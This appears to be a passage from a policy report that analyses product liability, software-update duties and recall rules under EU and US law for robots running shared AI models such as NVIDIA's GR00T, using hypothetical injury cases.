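The argument that suppliers never see the robot is also weaker when the supplier chooses the robot, as NVIDIA did with the Unitree G1 for its apple-picking model. NVIDIA trained the model on 402 demonstrations from that robot and evaluated it on a physical G1. It knew the body, the task and the training data, though not the customer's workplace. The April agreement still disclaims all warranties for this model and requires the user to indemnify NVIDIA. The suppliers' argument justifies disclaiming responsibility for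 a manufacturer's gripper or an integrator's floor plan, but not for faults that were already in the model or its software at release, such as the security flaws that researchers found in GR00T's code in 2025.

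## Who is liable when a modified robot injures someone

Someone injured by a robot can usually seek compensation under product liability law, which makes companies pay for harm from defective products, often without proof that they were careless. A shared model complicates the claim because several companies have shaped what the robot does. New European Union rules cover software and later changes to a product. In the United States, courts mostly apply state law that developed around physical goods.

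### The EU's liability directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older robots remain covered by the 1985 rules unless someone later modifies them so heavily that they count as new products.

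A directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must bring into force by the same date. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't sue a private company on the directive alone, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible. National laws may differ on a few points, such as how courts calculate compensation, so a claimant has to check the law that applies to her case.

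Four terms largely decide who pays:

- A *defect* is a lack of the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider foreseeable misuse, the effect of connected products and any ability to learn after sale. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.
- A *component* is any physical or digital item that is part of a product or connected to it. This includes a "related service", meaning a digital service without which the product can't perform one of its functions.
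- A change is within the *manufacturer's control* if the manufacturer makes it, authorises it or consents to it. A product also stays within the manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can supply updates. Leaving it technically possible for others to connect something to the product does not count as consent.
- A *substantial modification* is a change after sale that passes the threshold in product safety law. If that law sets no threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee. It must also create a hazard, change the nature of one or increase the risk.

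Software counts as a product whether it runs on a robot's own computer or on a supplier's servers, so a VLA on the robot and a planner such as ER 2 on Google's servers would both normally count as components. The robot maker is liable for the whole robot, including any defective component it integrated. The model supplier is also liable if a defect in its model made the robot defective.

When the robot maker and the supplier are both liable, the injured person can collect the full amount from either, so she can still claim everything from the supplier if the robot maker is bankrupt. No contract can limit what they owe her. A company that pays can try to recover a share from the other under national law, but a robot maker can't recover from a very small software company if it waived that right in their contract.

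If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer is liable as well. Someone injured by a Chinese robot could sue the European company that imported it. It is less clear who imports a model when a European robot maker downloads it from an American website.

Compensation covers injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property. It doesn't cover the robot itself or property used only for business, so a warehouse company couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of crushed stock.

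A supplier that gives its model away may fall outside these rules, because the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a retrained model would probably be exempt. NVIDIA's position is less certain because, although it charges nothing for GR00T N1.7, the directive also covers free products that a company supplies as part of its business, and NVIDIA sells the computers on which robots run the model. A court would also have to decide whether NVIDIA's licence gives users enough freedom to count as open source. Even if NVIDIA were exempt, a robot maker that built the model into its product would still be liable for the model's defects.

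Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when they put the product on the market. They can't use this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, the lack of an update needed for safety, a related service or a substantial modification, and that cause is within their control.

A component supplier has a further defence if the defect is due to the robot's design or the robot maker's instructions. Any manufacturer can argue that the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may remove this defence. That argument would be hard to make about safety lost in fine-tuning, because researchers have published warnings about this problem since 2023.

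The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product, but an ordinary update doesn't.

### When a modifier becomes the manufacturer

A robot maker that retrains a model is liable because it manufactures the robot, whether or not the retraining was a substantial modification. The definition matters more for companies that change a finished robot, such as integrators and business users. Three EU laws use similar terms for different purposes:

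| | Liability directive | Machinery Regulation | AI Act, Article 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the modifier takes on | Liability to injured people | The manufacturer's duty to meet safety requirements | The provider's duties for a high-risk AI system |
| What triggers it | A substantial modification outside the original manufacturer's control | An unforeseen change that adds risk and requires certain new protection | Own name on the system, a substantial modification, or a new purpose that makes it high-risk |
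| Main exception | The defect is in a part the modification didn't affect | Non-professional users who modify their own machine | High-risk AI in machinery, since July 2026 |
| When it applies | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | From 20 January 2027 | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), has the narrowest test for anyone other than an importer or distributor. The modification can be physical or digital, but the manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned it, and it must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

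A longer arm that needs a new light curtain wired into the emergency stop would pass this test. Retraining that lets a robot hand medicine to a toddler might not, because a fence or a stronger base would not remove the added risk. The liability directive uses the threshold in product safety law where there is one, so an integrator that retrained a factory robot this way might not count as its manufacturer. The original maker could then argue that the defect arose later and outside its control. If that argument succeeded, the injured person would be left with a negligence claim against the integrator. A court could close this gap by treating a guardrail that blocks such actions as a "protective device", but the regulation doesn't settle whether it is one.

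Integrators also often become manufacturers by turning partly completed machinery into a working machine. The regulation treats an arm as partly completed if it can't yet perform a specific application, but a robot that lacks only the software for an application its manufacturer foresaw already counts as machinery. Importers and distributors become manufacturers if they sell the product under their own name or change it in a way that might affect compliance.

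A company that retrains a home robot for sale could become its legal manufacturer more easily than one that retrains a factory robot. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's rules on electrical or radio equipment. For consumer products without a more specific threshold, the EU's General Product Safety Regulation of 2023 treats a company as the manufacturer if it makes an unforeseen change that affects safety and either increases the risk or alters the hazard, even if the change doesn't require a new guard. Changes that consumers make for their own use don't count.

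Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* points out that the EU did not change the Machinery Regulation's date when it amended the AI Act this summer. The new liability rules apply from 9 December, but the regulation's definition does not apply until 20 January. During those six weeks, courts will have to look to national safety rules or the directive's own test.

### What remains of the AI Act for robots

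Article 25 of the AI Act sets out when another company takes over the duties of a high-risk system's provider. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, by datalawgy, lists three triggers, which are putting one's own name on the system, modifying it substantially, and giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. A modification is substantial if the provider's original assessment did not plan for it and it either affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. Fine-tuning that makes the model less safe could meet this test even if no new guard is needed.

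Article 25 will not apply to most industrial robots, however. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in late July, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few provisions apply directly, and Article 25 isn't one of them. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, record-keeping and accident reporting, but they don't have to include Article 25. Unless the Commission goes further, the Machinery Regulation's narrower test will determine who becomes the manufacturer.

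Article 25 still matters for some other robots, such as surgical robots that count as medical devices. It applies to high-risk systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028, and to the sensitive uses that the act lists separately, such as some in employment, from 2 December 2027. The July regulation also allows fines when companies breach Article 25's duties to share information and cooperate. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities between companies.

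The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) and its *General FAQ*, a company that modifies such a model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases. The modification must use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The law firm Freshfields explains that a company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it should use a threshold of a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk.

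Ordinary fine-tuning for a robot falls far below the threshold of a third of 10²³ operations. A maker using eight graphics processors, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would do about 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations a day and take about four months to reach the threshold. Even then, the maker would mainly have to document its changes.

A VLA may not count as a general-purpose model because it generates movements, while the European Commission looks for the ability to generate language, images or video, along with more than 10²³ operations of training. A planner that outputs text fits that description better. The amount of computing is also a poor measure of physical danger, since raising a controller's speed limit can make a robot more dangerous and takes almost no computing. Staying below the threshold therefore does not affect whether a robot maker must compensate an injured person.

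### US law

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Many states follow the Restatements of Torts, which are summaries of the law written by an organization of judges, professors and lawyers. They aren't binding until a court adopts them. Under strict liability, a seller pays for harm caused by a defective product even if the seller was careful. The defect may be a manufacturing error, an unsafe design or a missing warning. Under negligence, the injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, for example by skipping tests after an update.

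A robot is clearly a product, but courts disagree about whether software is. The Restatement of 1998 defines products mainly as tangible goods, so a supplier of model weights can argue that strict liability doesn't apply. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about a chatbot app's design to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide after using the app. She also allowed the claim against Google to proceed on the theory that it had supplied a component and helped integrate it. The ruling only let the case continue, and a settlement followed, so suppliers have reason for caution but the legal question remains open.

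Under the component-parts doctrine, the supplier of a general-purpose part is liable if a defect in the part causes harm, but not merely because someone built a sound part into a dangerous product. In *Zaza v. Marquess & Nell* (1996), boiling water from a tank burned a worker at a coffee plant. New Jersey's highest court ruled for the company that had built the tank to a customer's specifications, because others were responsible for adding the safety devices. A model supplier could similarly argue that others were responsible for setting a robot's force limits.

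The main exception applies when a supplier substantially participates in integrating its component into the product's design. The supplier is then liable if the integration makes the product defective and the defect injures someone. General technical advice alone isn't enough, so publishing a fine-tuning script probably doesn't count. NVIDIA's apple-picking model is closer to the exception because NVIDIA did the retraining itself. Its inspection lab is a harder case. An engineer who only lists faults in a robot maker's design has a better defence than one who tells the maker how to redesign its stop system, so the doctrine could discourage NVIDIA from giving advice that would make robots safer.

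A robot maker has a similar defence if someone substantially changes the robot after sale, but the defence doesn't always work. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a meat grinder injured a teenager after someone had removed its guard. New York's highest court held that a manufacturer may have a duty to warn about foreseeable modifications even when those modifications defeat a claim about the original design.

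Injured workers are likely to be the first to test these rules. Workers' compensation usually prevents them from suing their employer, even if the employer acted as the integrator, so they have a strong reason to sue the robot maker and the model supplier.

The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law for unsafe design or missing warnings. Under the bill, a company that deploys an AI system and substantially modifies it could be liable as a developer. The bill would remove much of the doubt about whether weights are a product, but courts would still have to decide which company's work made a robot defective. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

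### What a claimant has to prove

Under the European Union's directive, the claimant must prove her injury, the defect and the causal link between them, but she doesn't have to prove carelessness. Once she has made a plausible case, the court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results or the robot's records. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product is defective. The court also presumes a defect if she shows an obvious malfunction or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury.

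Another presumption could matter even more for models with billions of weights. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove even after evidence is disclosed, the injured person only has to show that it is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works internally. The company can still rebut any of these presumptions.

American claimants can also demand documents from the other side, but they usually need an expert to show what went wrong, and there is no general presumption in their favor when the technology is complex. Many states require a claimant who says a design is defective to show a reasonable alternative. Training the model with refusal examples, as Chen and colleagues did, could serve as that alternative, though the robot maker would reply that results from a single robot arm prove little about its product.

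The following six hypothetical cases apply these rules. Unless stated otherwise, the robot maker retrained a supplier's VLA and sold the robot after 9 December 2026, and the injured person is a warehouse visitor.

### A fault in the untouched base model

Suppose the vision part of the VLA often fails to recognise people in wheelchairs, and the robot maker froze that part during fine-tuning. The fault is then the supplier's, because the robot maker did not change the part that failed.

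In the EU, the robot maker is liable even though it didn't cause the defect. The supplier is also liable if the visitor shows that the model was defective and made the robot defective, unless the open-source exemption applies. Running the original model on the robot's camera recordings would provide good evidence of whether the model was defective. In the United States, the component-parts doctrine wouldn't protect the supplier, because the component itself is defective, but the supplier could argue that model weights aren't a product.

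How much safety people can expect from a general model is unsettled. A supplier could argue that it never offered the model as a person detector and that the robot needed a separate one. This amounts to blaming the robot's design, a valid defence for a component supplier in the EU. The argument would be weaker if the supplier had advertised the model for work near people.

### A safe behaviour lost in fine-tuning

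Suppose a robot running the base model reliably stops when a hand enters its workspace, but no longer does after the manufacturer fine-tunes the model on harmless packing demonstrations. The robot then crushes a visitor's fingers.

The robot maker is liable in the EU, and probably in the United States, because it sold a robot with an unsafe design. The injured visitor doesn't need to know which weights changed to prove the cause. Her experts could run the original and modified models many times on the same scenes.

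The injured visitor's claim against the model's supplier is much less certain. The supplier would argue that the model was safe when released and that someone else's training made it defective. The visitor could reply that robot models are made to be fine-tuned, so one that loses its safety under ordinary fine-tuning was defective from the start. Courts would have to decide whether fine-tuning is a foreseeable use, like driving a car in the rain, or a redesign.

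The injured person can also rely on the EU's definition of control. It includes modifications that a manufacturer "authorises or consents to", and a licence that permits fine-tuning authorises it in writing. Read literally, the definition would deprive the supplier of the later-defect defence for any modification its licence allows. An open licence would then be very risky, because the supplier could become liable for modifications made by companies it has never heard of. A court might therefore require consent to the particular modification. Either way, the supplier could still argue that the defect came from the robot's design.

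In the United States, the supplier of a sound component would probably defeat a design-defect claim. A claim that the supplier failed to warn about the risks of fine-tuning has a better chance, though a clear warning in the model card would weaken it, since the robot maker is an expert buyer.

### A body the model never suited

Suppose a robot maker moves a VLA from the light arm to the heavier body in the earlier calculation and keeps the same speed. The robot then hits the visitor's chest with more force than the limit for brief contact allows.

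This is the clearest of the six cases. The robot maker chose the body and the speed, so it is liable under both systems. The visitor can prove the defect from the robot's mass and speed, without examining the model. Exceeding the force limit is strong evidence that the robot was unsafe, but it doesn't automatically trigger the EU presumption for breaking a mandatory rule, because the limit comes from a voluntary specification.

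In the EU, the supplier can normally cite the robot's design as a defense, and in the United States it can cite the component-parts doctrine. Both defenses weaken if the supplier recommended the model for that robot body or helped set its speed.

If an integrator built the complete installation and its heavy gripper led to the injury, the injured person can sue the integrator as the manufacturer. If the integrator only modified a finished machine, whether it is liable as a manufacturer depends on whether the gripper made new protective measures necessary. A lower speed limit in the existing controller might not count as a new protective measure, even though it would have prevented the injury. The original robot maker may share liability if it should have expected such grippers and its instructions did not account for the extra mass.

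### A fix that the supplier issued but the maker never shipped

Suppose the supplier discovers in March that its model misjudges distances to people and publishes corrected weights. The robot maker doesn't adapt the fix, and in October the robot injures the visitor.

The EU directive doesn't require anyone to supply updates. But the robot maker can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose later if the robot lacked an update needed for safety and the maker was able to provide one. The visitor still has to prove that the robot was unsafe without the update, because the existence of a better version doesn't prove that the old one was defective. The supplier's notes on the corrected weights could help her.

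Publishing the fix doesn't free the supplier from liability for a defect that was already in the model at release. The supplier might recover its share from the robot maker, depending on national law. If the fault arose later, for instance because attackers discovered a new way to take over the robot, the supplier could argue that installing the fix was beyond its control.

The same distinction applies if the robot maker shipped the fix and the warehouse ignored it. If the defect was there from the start, the warehouse's inaction doesn't reduce what the maker owes the visitor. If the only problem was a missing security update, the maker isn't liable for the owner's failure to install it. An owner who is injured after carelessly ignoring the update may receive less compensation or none.

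US law puts less pressure on the robot maker to update. Many states require a manufacturer to warn customers about a danger it discovers after sale, if a reasonable company would warn them. Under the Restatement of 1998, a company has no general duty to recall a product without a government order, but it must carry out a voluntary recall with care. Whether the law should treat a software fix like a recall is an open question, especially when the fix costs little to send. The visitor can avoid that question by suing over the original defect, if she can prove it existed at sale.

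### A fix that causes the injury

Suppose an update makes a humanoid stop whenever its cameras see steam. It stops in mid-step, falls and breaks the visitor's leg.

If the robot maker supplied the update, it can't use the EU's later-defect defence, even if it was trying to make the robot safer, because the software was within its control. If the supplier replaced a planner on its own servers, both companies may be liable, because the supplier made the defective version and the robot maker built the robot around a service that it allowed the supplier to change. In a similar example in the directive, a television manufacturer remains liable alongside the maker of a defective video app that the buyer downloads later.

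The visitor needs to show that the new version was unsafe, and comparing it with the old one would help. That comparison may be impossible if the supplier has shut down the old model, as Google planned to do with ER 1.6. A court could then use the presumption for complex technology, or the one that applies when a company fails to hand over evidence it still has.

In the United States, a person injured when a robot falls after a remote update could sue the company that released the update for negligence, arguing that it skipped tests or did not release the update in stages. Strict liability is harder to establish for a model that runs on a server, because the model looks more like a service than a product. The injured person has a better chance with a strict liability claim against the robot maker, arguing that the robot itself was defective because a remote update could make it fall.

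### An owner who installs another model

Suppose a warehouse company removes the robot maker's VLA and installs one downloaded from the internet. The new model swings the robot's arm into a visitor.

The original robot maker has a good defence under both EU and US law if it neither supplied nor approved the new model. In the EU, failing to block other software doesn't count as consent. The maker can still be liable if one of its own parts, such as a force limiter that should have worked with any model, contributed to the injury. In the United States, it might also have had a duty to warn if it could have foreseen that the model would be replaced, under the reasoning in *Liriano*.

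In the EU, the warehouse company may become the manufacturer if the swap is a substantial modification. Under the narrow machinery test, a new model counts as one only if it makes certain new protection necessary. If it doesn't, the visitor can still sue the company for negligence, but she would have to show that the company should have tested the new model or kept people away. The new model's supplier is liable in the EU if its model is a defective product, unless the open-source exemption applies.

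The result may be different if the robot maker sells its robot as a platform for customers' own models. The maker has then foreseen that customers will replace the model, so doing so may not be a substantial modification. The maker would be in a stronger position if it listed the models it had tested and kept the speed and force limits in a controller that customers can't change.

EU law doesn't treat a private owner as a manufacturer for modifying her own robot at home. A guest injured by it would have to rely on ordinary national liability law and would usually need to prove that the owner was careless. If a hobbyist supplied the model for free, there may be no company to sue, so the guest might also depend on the owner's household insurance.

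## Who must supply fixes and for how long

Liability law deals with a missing fix only after someone gets hurt. Other laws require companies to act earlier, and they involve four duties: watching for faults in robots already sold, telling the people who need to know, producing a fix, and installing it or withdrawing the robot. One company can seldom do all four. A warehouse operator may be the first to notice that a robot stops too late, the model supplier may be the only company that can correct the base weights, and the robot maker usually controls what its robots will install.

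Who has each duty today depends on the country, the place of use and whether the fault is a security flaw:

| Duty | Security flaw in the EU | Other dangerous fault in the EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch for faults | Robot maker, from December 2027 | Robot maker | Employer, for robots at work |
| Tell others | Robot maker, since September 2026, if attackers are using the flaw | Robot maker, once it has reason to think the robot is dangerous | Makers and sellers of home robots |
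| Produce a fix | Robot maker, from December 2027 | Robot maker, unless it withdraws or recalls the robot | Maker of a home robot, if it agrees to a recall or the regulator orders one |
| Install it or withdraw the robot | Robot maker offers the update, and the owner usually installs it | Robot maker, and the employer for robots at work | Employer, or the maker of a home robot in a recall |

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission requires companies to report a possible serious hazard in a home robot within 24 hours. Workplace safety law applies mainly to the employer, who may be unable to change the model. The table omits the model supplier because it has these duties only if it counts as a manufacturer itself.

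### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for nearly all products with software that can connect to a device or network. It covers most robots, but not those under the EU's medical device rules. One of its stated reasons is "the insufficient and inconsistent provision of security updates", which was also the problem with Android phones.

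The reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026, including to robots sold before then. If a robot maker learns that attackers are using a flaw in its product, it must report to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency:

1. Within 24 hours it sends an early warning.
2. Within 72 hours it describes the flaw, the attack and any measures that users can take.
3. Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, it sends a final report.

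It must also inform affected users. But a company that learns of a flaw from researchers, as NVIDIA did with GR00T's code in 2025, doesn't have to report it under this rule unless attackers have used it.

The main duties start on 11 December 2027. They cover robots that went on the market earlier only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. For later robots, the maker must handle security flaws throughout a support period that reflects how long it expects the robot to be in use. The minimum is five years, or the expected period of use if that is shorter. A maker that expects its factory robot to be in use for 12 years can't stop handling flaws after five.

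At the time of purchase, the maker must state the month and year when support ends. This would have helped the phone buyers in the FTC's study, who had no easy way to compare support. Each security update must also stay available for at least ten years or until support ends, whichever is later.

Makers must supply security updates without delay, normally free of charge, and separately from new features where technically feasible. A fix of a few lines of code is fairly easy to supply separately, but a new set of weights is harder to divide, because the training that removed a weakness may also have changed other behavior, such as how the robot picks up a cup.

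### Duties between the supplier and the robot maker

A robot maker has to check the components it buys or downloads. The European Union's *Article 13 Obligations of manufacturers* (2024) gives four possible checks, and the maker should consider at least one of them, depending on the risk:

- whether the component's manufacturer has shown that it complies with the act, for instance with a CE mark
- whether the component gets regular security updates
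- whether public databases list any vulnerabilities in it
- whether it passes additional security tests

Once someone had published the flaws in GR00T's code, a maker could have found them by searching a database. But none of the first three checks would show whether fine-tuning had made the robot more likely to put a tissue box on a lit burner.

A robot maker that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component and address it in its own product. If the robot maker writes a fix, it must share the code or documentation with them. Had these duties applied to the LeRobot flaw, a maker that kept the old version of LeRobot for its retrained copy of GR00T N1.5 would not have been allowed to wait seven months for Hugging Face. It would have had to protect its own robots and send any fix it developed to Hugging Face, but not to other robot makers, who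 would have depended on Hugging Face to pass it on.

An integrator that substantially modifies a robot and supplies it to a customer takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part it changed, or for the entire robot if the change affects the security of the whole. Under this act, a modification is substantial if it affects compliance with the security requirements or changes the robot's intended purpose. A warehouse company that retrains a robot only for its own use doesn't take on these duties, because it doesn't supply the robot to anyone.

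The supplier's duties depend on how it releases the model. The act puts lighter duties on "open-source software stewards", organisations that give sustained support to open software meant for commercial use without being its manufacturer. A steward must have a written security policy and cooperate with the authorities. It must also report flaws that attackers are using, to the extent that it helps develop the software. It is not bound by the five-year support period, and authorities can't fine it for breaches of the act.

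NVIDIA could argue that it is at most a steward for GR00T, but its computer sales and licence terms raise the same doubts as under the liability directive. The act treats an open-source component for other companies' products as commercial only if its original manufacturer makes money from it or, in some cases, intends to make money through a related platform. Robot makers can expect security fixes for at least five years if NVIDIA is a manufacturer under the act, but they may have to write the fixes themselves if it is a steward.

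A planner that runs on a supplier's servers may also fall outside the act. The act covers remote processing only if the robot can't perform one of its functions without it and the robot maker developed the software or had it developed under its responsibility. Google develops ER 2 for many customers, so the act probably doesn't cover that planner, although separate EU rules cover the security of cloud companies.

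### When there is no attacker

Suppose a home robot that nobody has hacked overestimates its distance from a toddler by 30 cm and hits her with its arm. The Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't require the maker to fix this flaw, because the European Union defines a vulnerability as a flaw "that can be exploited by a cyber threat". This is open to some argument, since EU law defines "cyber threat" broadly enough to include events as well as deliberate actions. But the reporting duty applies only if a "malicious actor" has used the flaw.

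The same weakness could fall under the act if an attacker could trigger it. If a printed pattern on a child's shirt reliably made the robot misjudge distance, someone could use such patterns on purpose, and the maker would have to treat the weakness as a vulnerability. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) describes a clearer example, a flaw found in early 2026 that gave remote access to as many as 7,000 home robots. The act would have required the maker to fix that flaw even if nobody got hurt, but it may not require a fix for a distance error that injures children if no attacker could trigger it.

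If no more specific EU safety rules apply, the Cyber Resilience Act leaves such risks in consumer products to the General Product Safety Regulation. The regulation requires manufacturers to investigate complaints and accidents. If they have reason to believe a product is dangerous, they must immediately warn consumers and the authorities, and correct, withdraw or recall the product. In a recall, consumers normally get a choice between at least two of repair, replacement and refund. So the maker of the home robot would have to act on the distance error, but it could offer a refund instead of correcting the model.

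The Machinery Regulation will require similar action for factory robots from January 2027. A maker that has reason to believe its robot doesn't meet the safety requirements must correct, withdraw or recall it. The regulation also requires software-based safety systems to record data about their safety decisions, and authorities can request this data for a year after it is collected. These records would help an investigator if a machine-learning system for detecting people failed. The regulation doesn't require them for a VLA with no safety function, even if the VLA chose the movement that hurt someone.

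The AI Act has the most suitable monitoring duty. Providers of high-risk systems must collect performance data throughout the system's life and must normally report serious incidents within 15 days. But since the July amendment, these rules don't apply directly to machinery, and the replacement requirements aren't due until August 2028.

These laws give the robot maker most of the responsibility for faults that involve no attacker, but they set no minimum period for supplying fixes and no deadline for adapting a supplier's corrected model. They also rarely apply to the supplier. If NVIDIA discovered that GR00T often misjudged distances to children, EU safety law might not require it to tell robot makers, because a general VLA is neither a consumer product nor a safety component.

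### Phones and cars as models for an update duty

Two industries already have rules for this problem. The EU's design rules for smartphones and tablets, in force since 20 June 2025, cover manufacturers that alter someone else's operating system. Owners usually can't change the operating system, so they depend on the manufacturer's updates (European Union, 2023).

The European Commission's *New EU rules for durable, energy-efficient and repairable smartphones and tablets* (2025) gives a minimum support period of five years from the date the last unit of a model is sold. Someone who buys a phone at launch therefore gets at least seven years of support if the model stays on sale for two. Security updates must be available within four months of release and new functions within six, according to iFixit's *Ecodesign for Smartphones Now in Effect*. heise online's *Guaranteed updates and repairability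 for smartphones in the EU from June 20* reports that the updates must be free.

These summaries leave out a weakness in the regulation. Its annex says that manufacturers must make updates available for free "if they provide" them, so a manufacturer that never updates its phones could argue that it owes nothing. That reading would exempt the worst performers.

The four-month period also starts late, because for Android it begins when Google publishes the updated source code. Farhang and colleagues found an average delay of 325 days between a Linux fix and Google's bulletin. With that delay, a manufacturer could meet the deadline and still deliver a fix more than 14 months after Linux developers wrote it.

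A similar deadline for robots would start when the supplier released corrected weights. In the earlier example of four makers and 10,000 robots, a 120-day deadline would cut exposure from 1.81 million to 840,000 robot-days. Nearly all makers would find meeting it harder than phone companies do. The behavioural test described earlier needs 920 hours of trials, which would take one robot 115 days at eight hours a day. A maker would need several test robots or a good simulator, and an interim measure such as a lower speed limit while it worked on the fix.

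In the car industry, the vehicle manufacturer is responsible for the whole vehicle, even though other companies write much of its software. UN Regulation 156, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024, requires the manufacturer to have an approved system for managing updates. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must identify which vehicles it suits, check how it interacts with other systems and decide whether it affects the vehicle's approval. If a wireless update fails, the car must return to the previous version or go into a safe state. But the regulation doesn't require manufacturers to produce fixes or set a support period.

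US recall law makes carmakers responsible for fixing safety defects, including those in equipment that came with the car, whoever made the part. The carmaker must notify the regulator within five working days of finding a safety defect and offer a free remedy. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because its Autopilot driver-assistance system did too little to keep drivers attentive, and it sent the fix as an over-the-air software update. In April 2024, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, partly because cars that had received it were still crashing.

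| | EU smartphone rules | UN Regulation 156 | US vehicle recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for a supplier's code | Phone manufacturer or importer | Vehicle manufacturer | Vehicle manufacturer |
| What starts the duty | An operating system update | The manufacturer's decision to send an update | A safety defect |
| How long it lasts | Five years after the last sale | No minimum support period | Free remedy for cars up to 15 years old |
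| Deadline for the fix | Four months for security, six for new functions | None | A reasonable time |

The recall model would suit the distance error better than the phone model, because a danger triggers the duty whether or not the supplier releases anything. But a car manufacturer can require its suppliers by contract to cooperate, while a robot maker that downloads GR00T accepts a licence in which NVIDIA promises no fixes. The robot maker could therefore be responsible for a fault that it can't correct.

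### A bankrupt robot maker

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that is closing down and can no longer meet its duties must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, the users before it closes. An importer or distributor that learns the manufacturer has closed must do the same. Nobody has to take over the updates, and the rule that updates stay available for ten years has little effect if no one pays for the server that hosts them.

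A company willing to take over from an insolvent robot maker would need its source code, the retrained weights, and the cryptographic key used to sign updates so that the robots accept them as genuine. Preferably, it would also have the demonstrations used in the retraining. An administrator might sell these to different buyers. Without the key, even the model supplier might be unable to install a fix on the robots.

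Embodied, which made a children's robot called Moxie, announced in late 2024 that it was closing. Moxie relied on language models on remote servers and would lose most of its functions without them. Embodied released an update that let owners run a replacement server themselves. This kept some robots working, but it depended on the company choosing to release the update while it was closing and on parents having the technical skill to run a server.

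US vehicle law is tougher because a manufacturer's bankruptcy doesn't cancel its recall duties. When the electric car company Fisker went bankrupt in 2024, it at first said owners would have to pay for the labour in recall repairs, but it dropped that plan after the government objected. The law can give owners a claim on a bankrupt company's remaining money, but it can't ensure that there will be engineers to write the next fix.

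A supplier's failure does less damage in the car industry. Takata, whose airbags could explode and throw metal at drivers, filed for bankruptcy in 2017, but the car manufacturers still had to replace the airbags because the law treated them as part of the car. A similar rule would protect robot owners if a model supplier failed, provided the robot maker could replace or repair the model.

### A withdrawn base model

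A robot can outlast its base model by many years. Google scheduled the shutdown of ER 1.6 less than five months after its release, while a robot sold in the EU from December 2027 will usually need at least five years of security support. The robot maker may consider the support periods of important components when it sets its own, but they don't allow it to go below the minimum. If the robot's planner is no longer available, the maker has to switch to another one or find some other way to keep the robot secure.

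Downloaded weights keep working after a supplier withdraws them, but new fixes stop. The Cyber Resilience Act lets the manufacturer of a software product fix only its latest version if users of older versions can upgrade for free and without extra costs to adjust their hardware and software environment. A robot maker that upgrades from GR00T N1.6 to N1.7 has to repeat its fine-tuning and tests. It could argue that these are extra costs, so NVIDIA must keep fixing N1.6. NVIDIA could reply that retraining is part of the robot maker's own product development, or that NVIDIA is only a steward and this rule doesn't apply to it. The act doesn't resolve this question for retrained models.

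### When trade rules separate the supplier and the maker

On 28 July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-produced mobile robots to its Covered List, which bars new models of listed equipment from the approval they need for import or sale. The FCC's notice (2026) covers "all foreign-produced advanced robotic devices", whatever the producer's nationality, unless the Department of War approves an exception, although news reports presented it as a ban on Chinese robots. China has about 85% of the humanoid market, according to *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (Chan, 2026).

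The definition includes ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds and have a sensor, a network connection and controlling software, but fixed industrial arms are exempt. Tom's Hardware's *FCC robot ban covers any ground robot over 4.4 pounds* notes that the software explicitly includes "AI or machine-learning model weights". According to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a robot counts as domestic only if its maker builds it in the United States and more than 65% of its component costs are domestic, rising to 75% in 2029. The origin of the model doesn't decide whether a robot is foreign. A humanoid assembled in Ohio from $20,000 of parts, $8,000 of them foreign, would fail because only 60% of its component costs are domestic.

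Owners can keep their robots, and shops can keep selling models the FCC has already approved, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). But under rules from December 2025, listed equipment can't use the normal procedure for changing an approved product. Without an exception, the new listing would have blocked even security patches for robots already in American homes.

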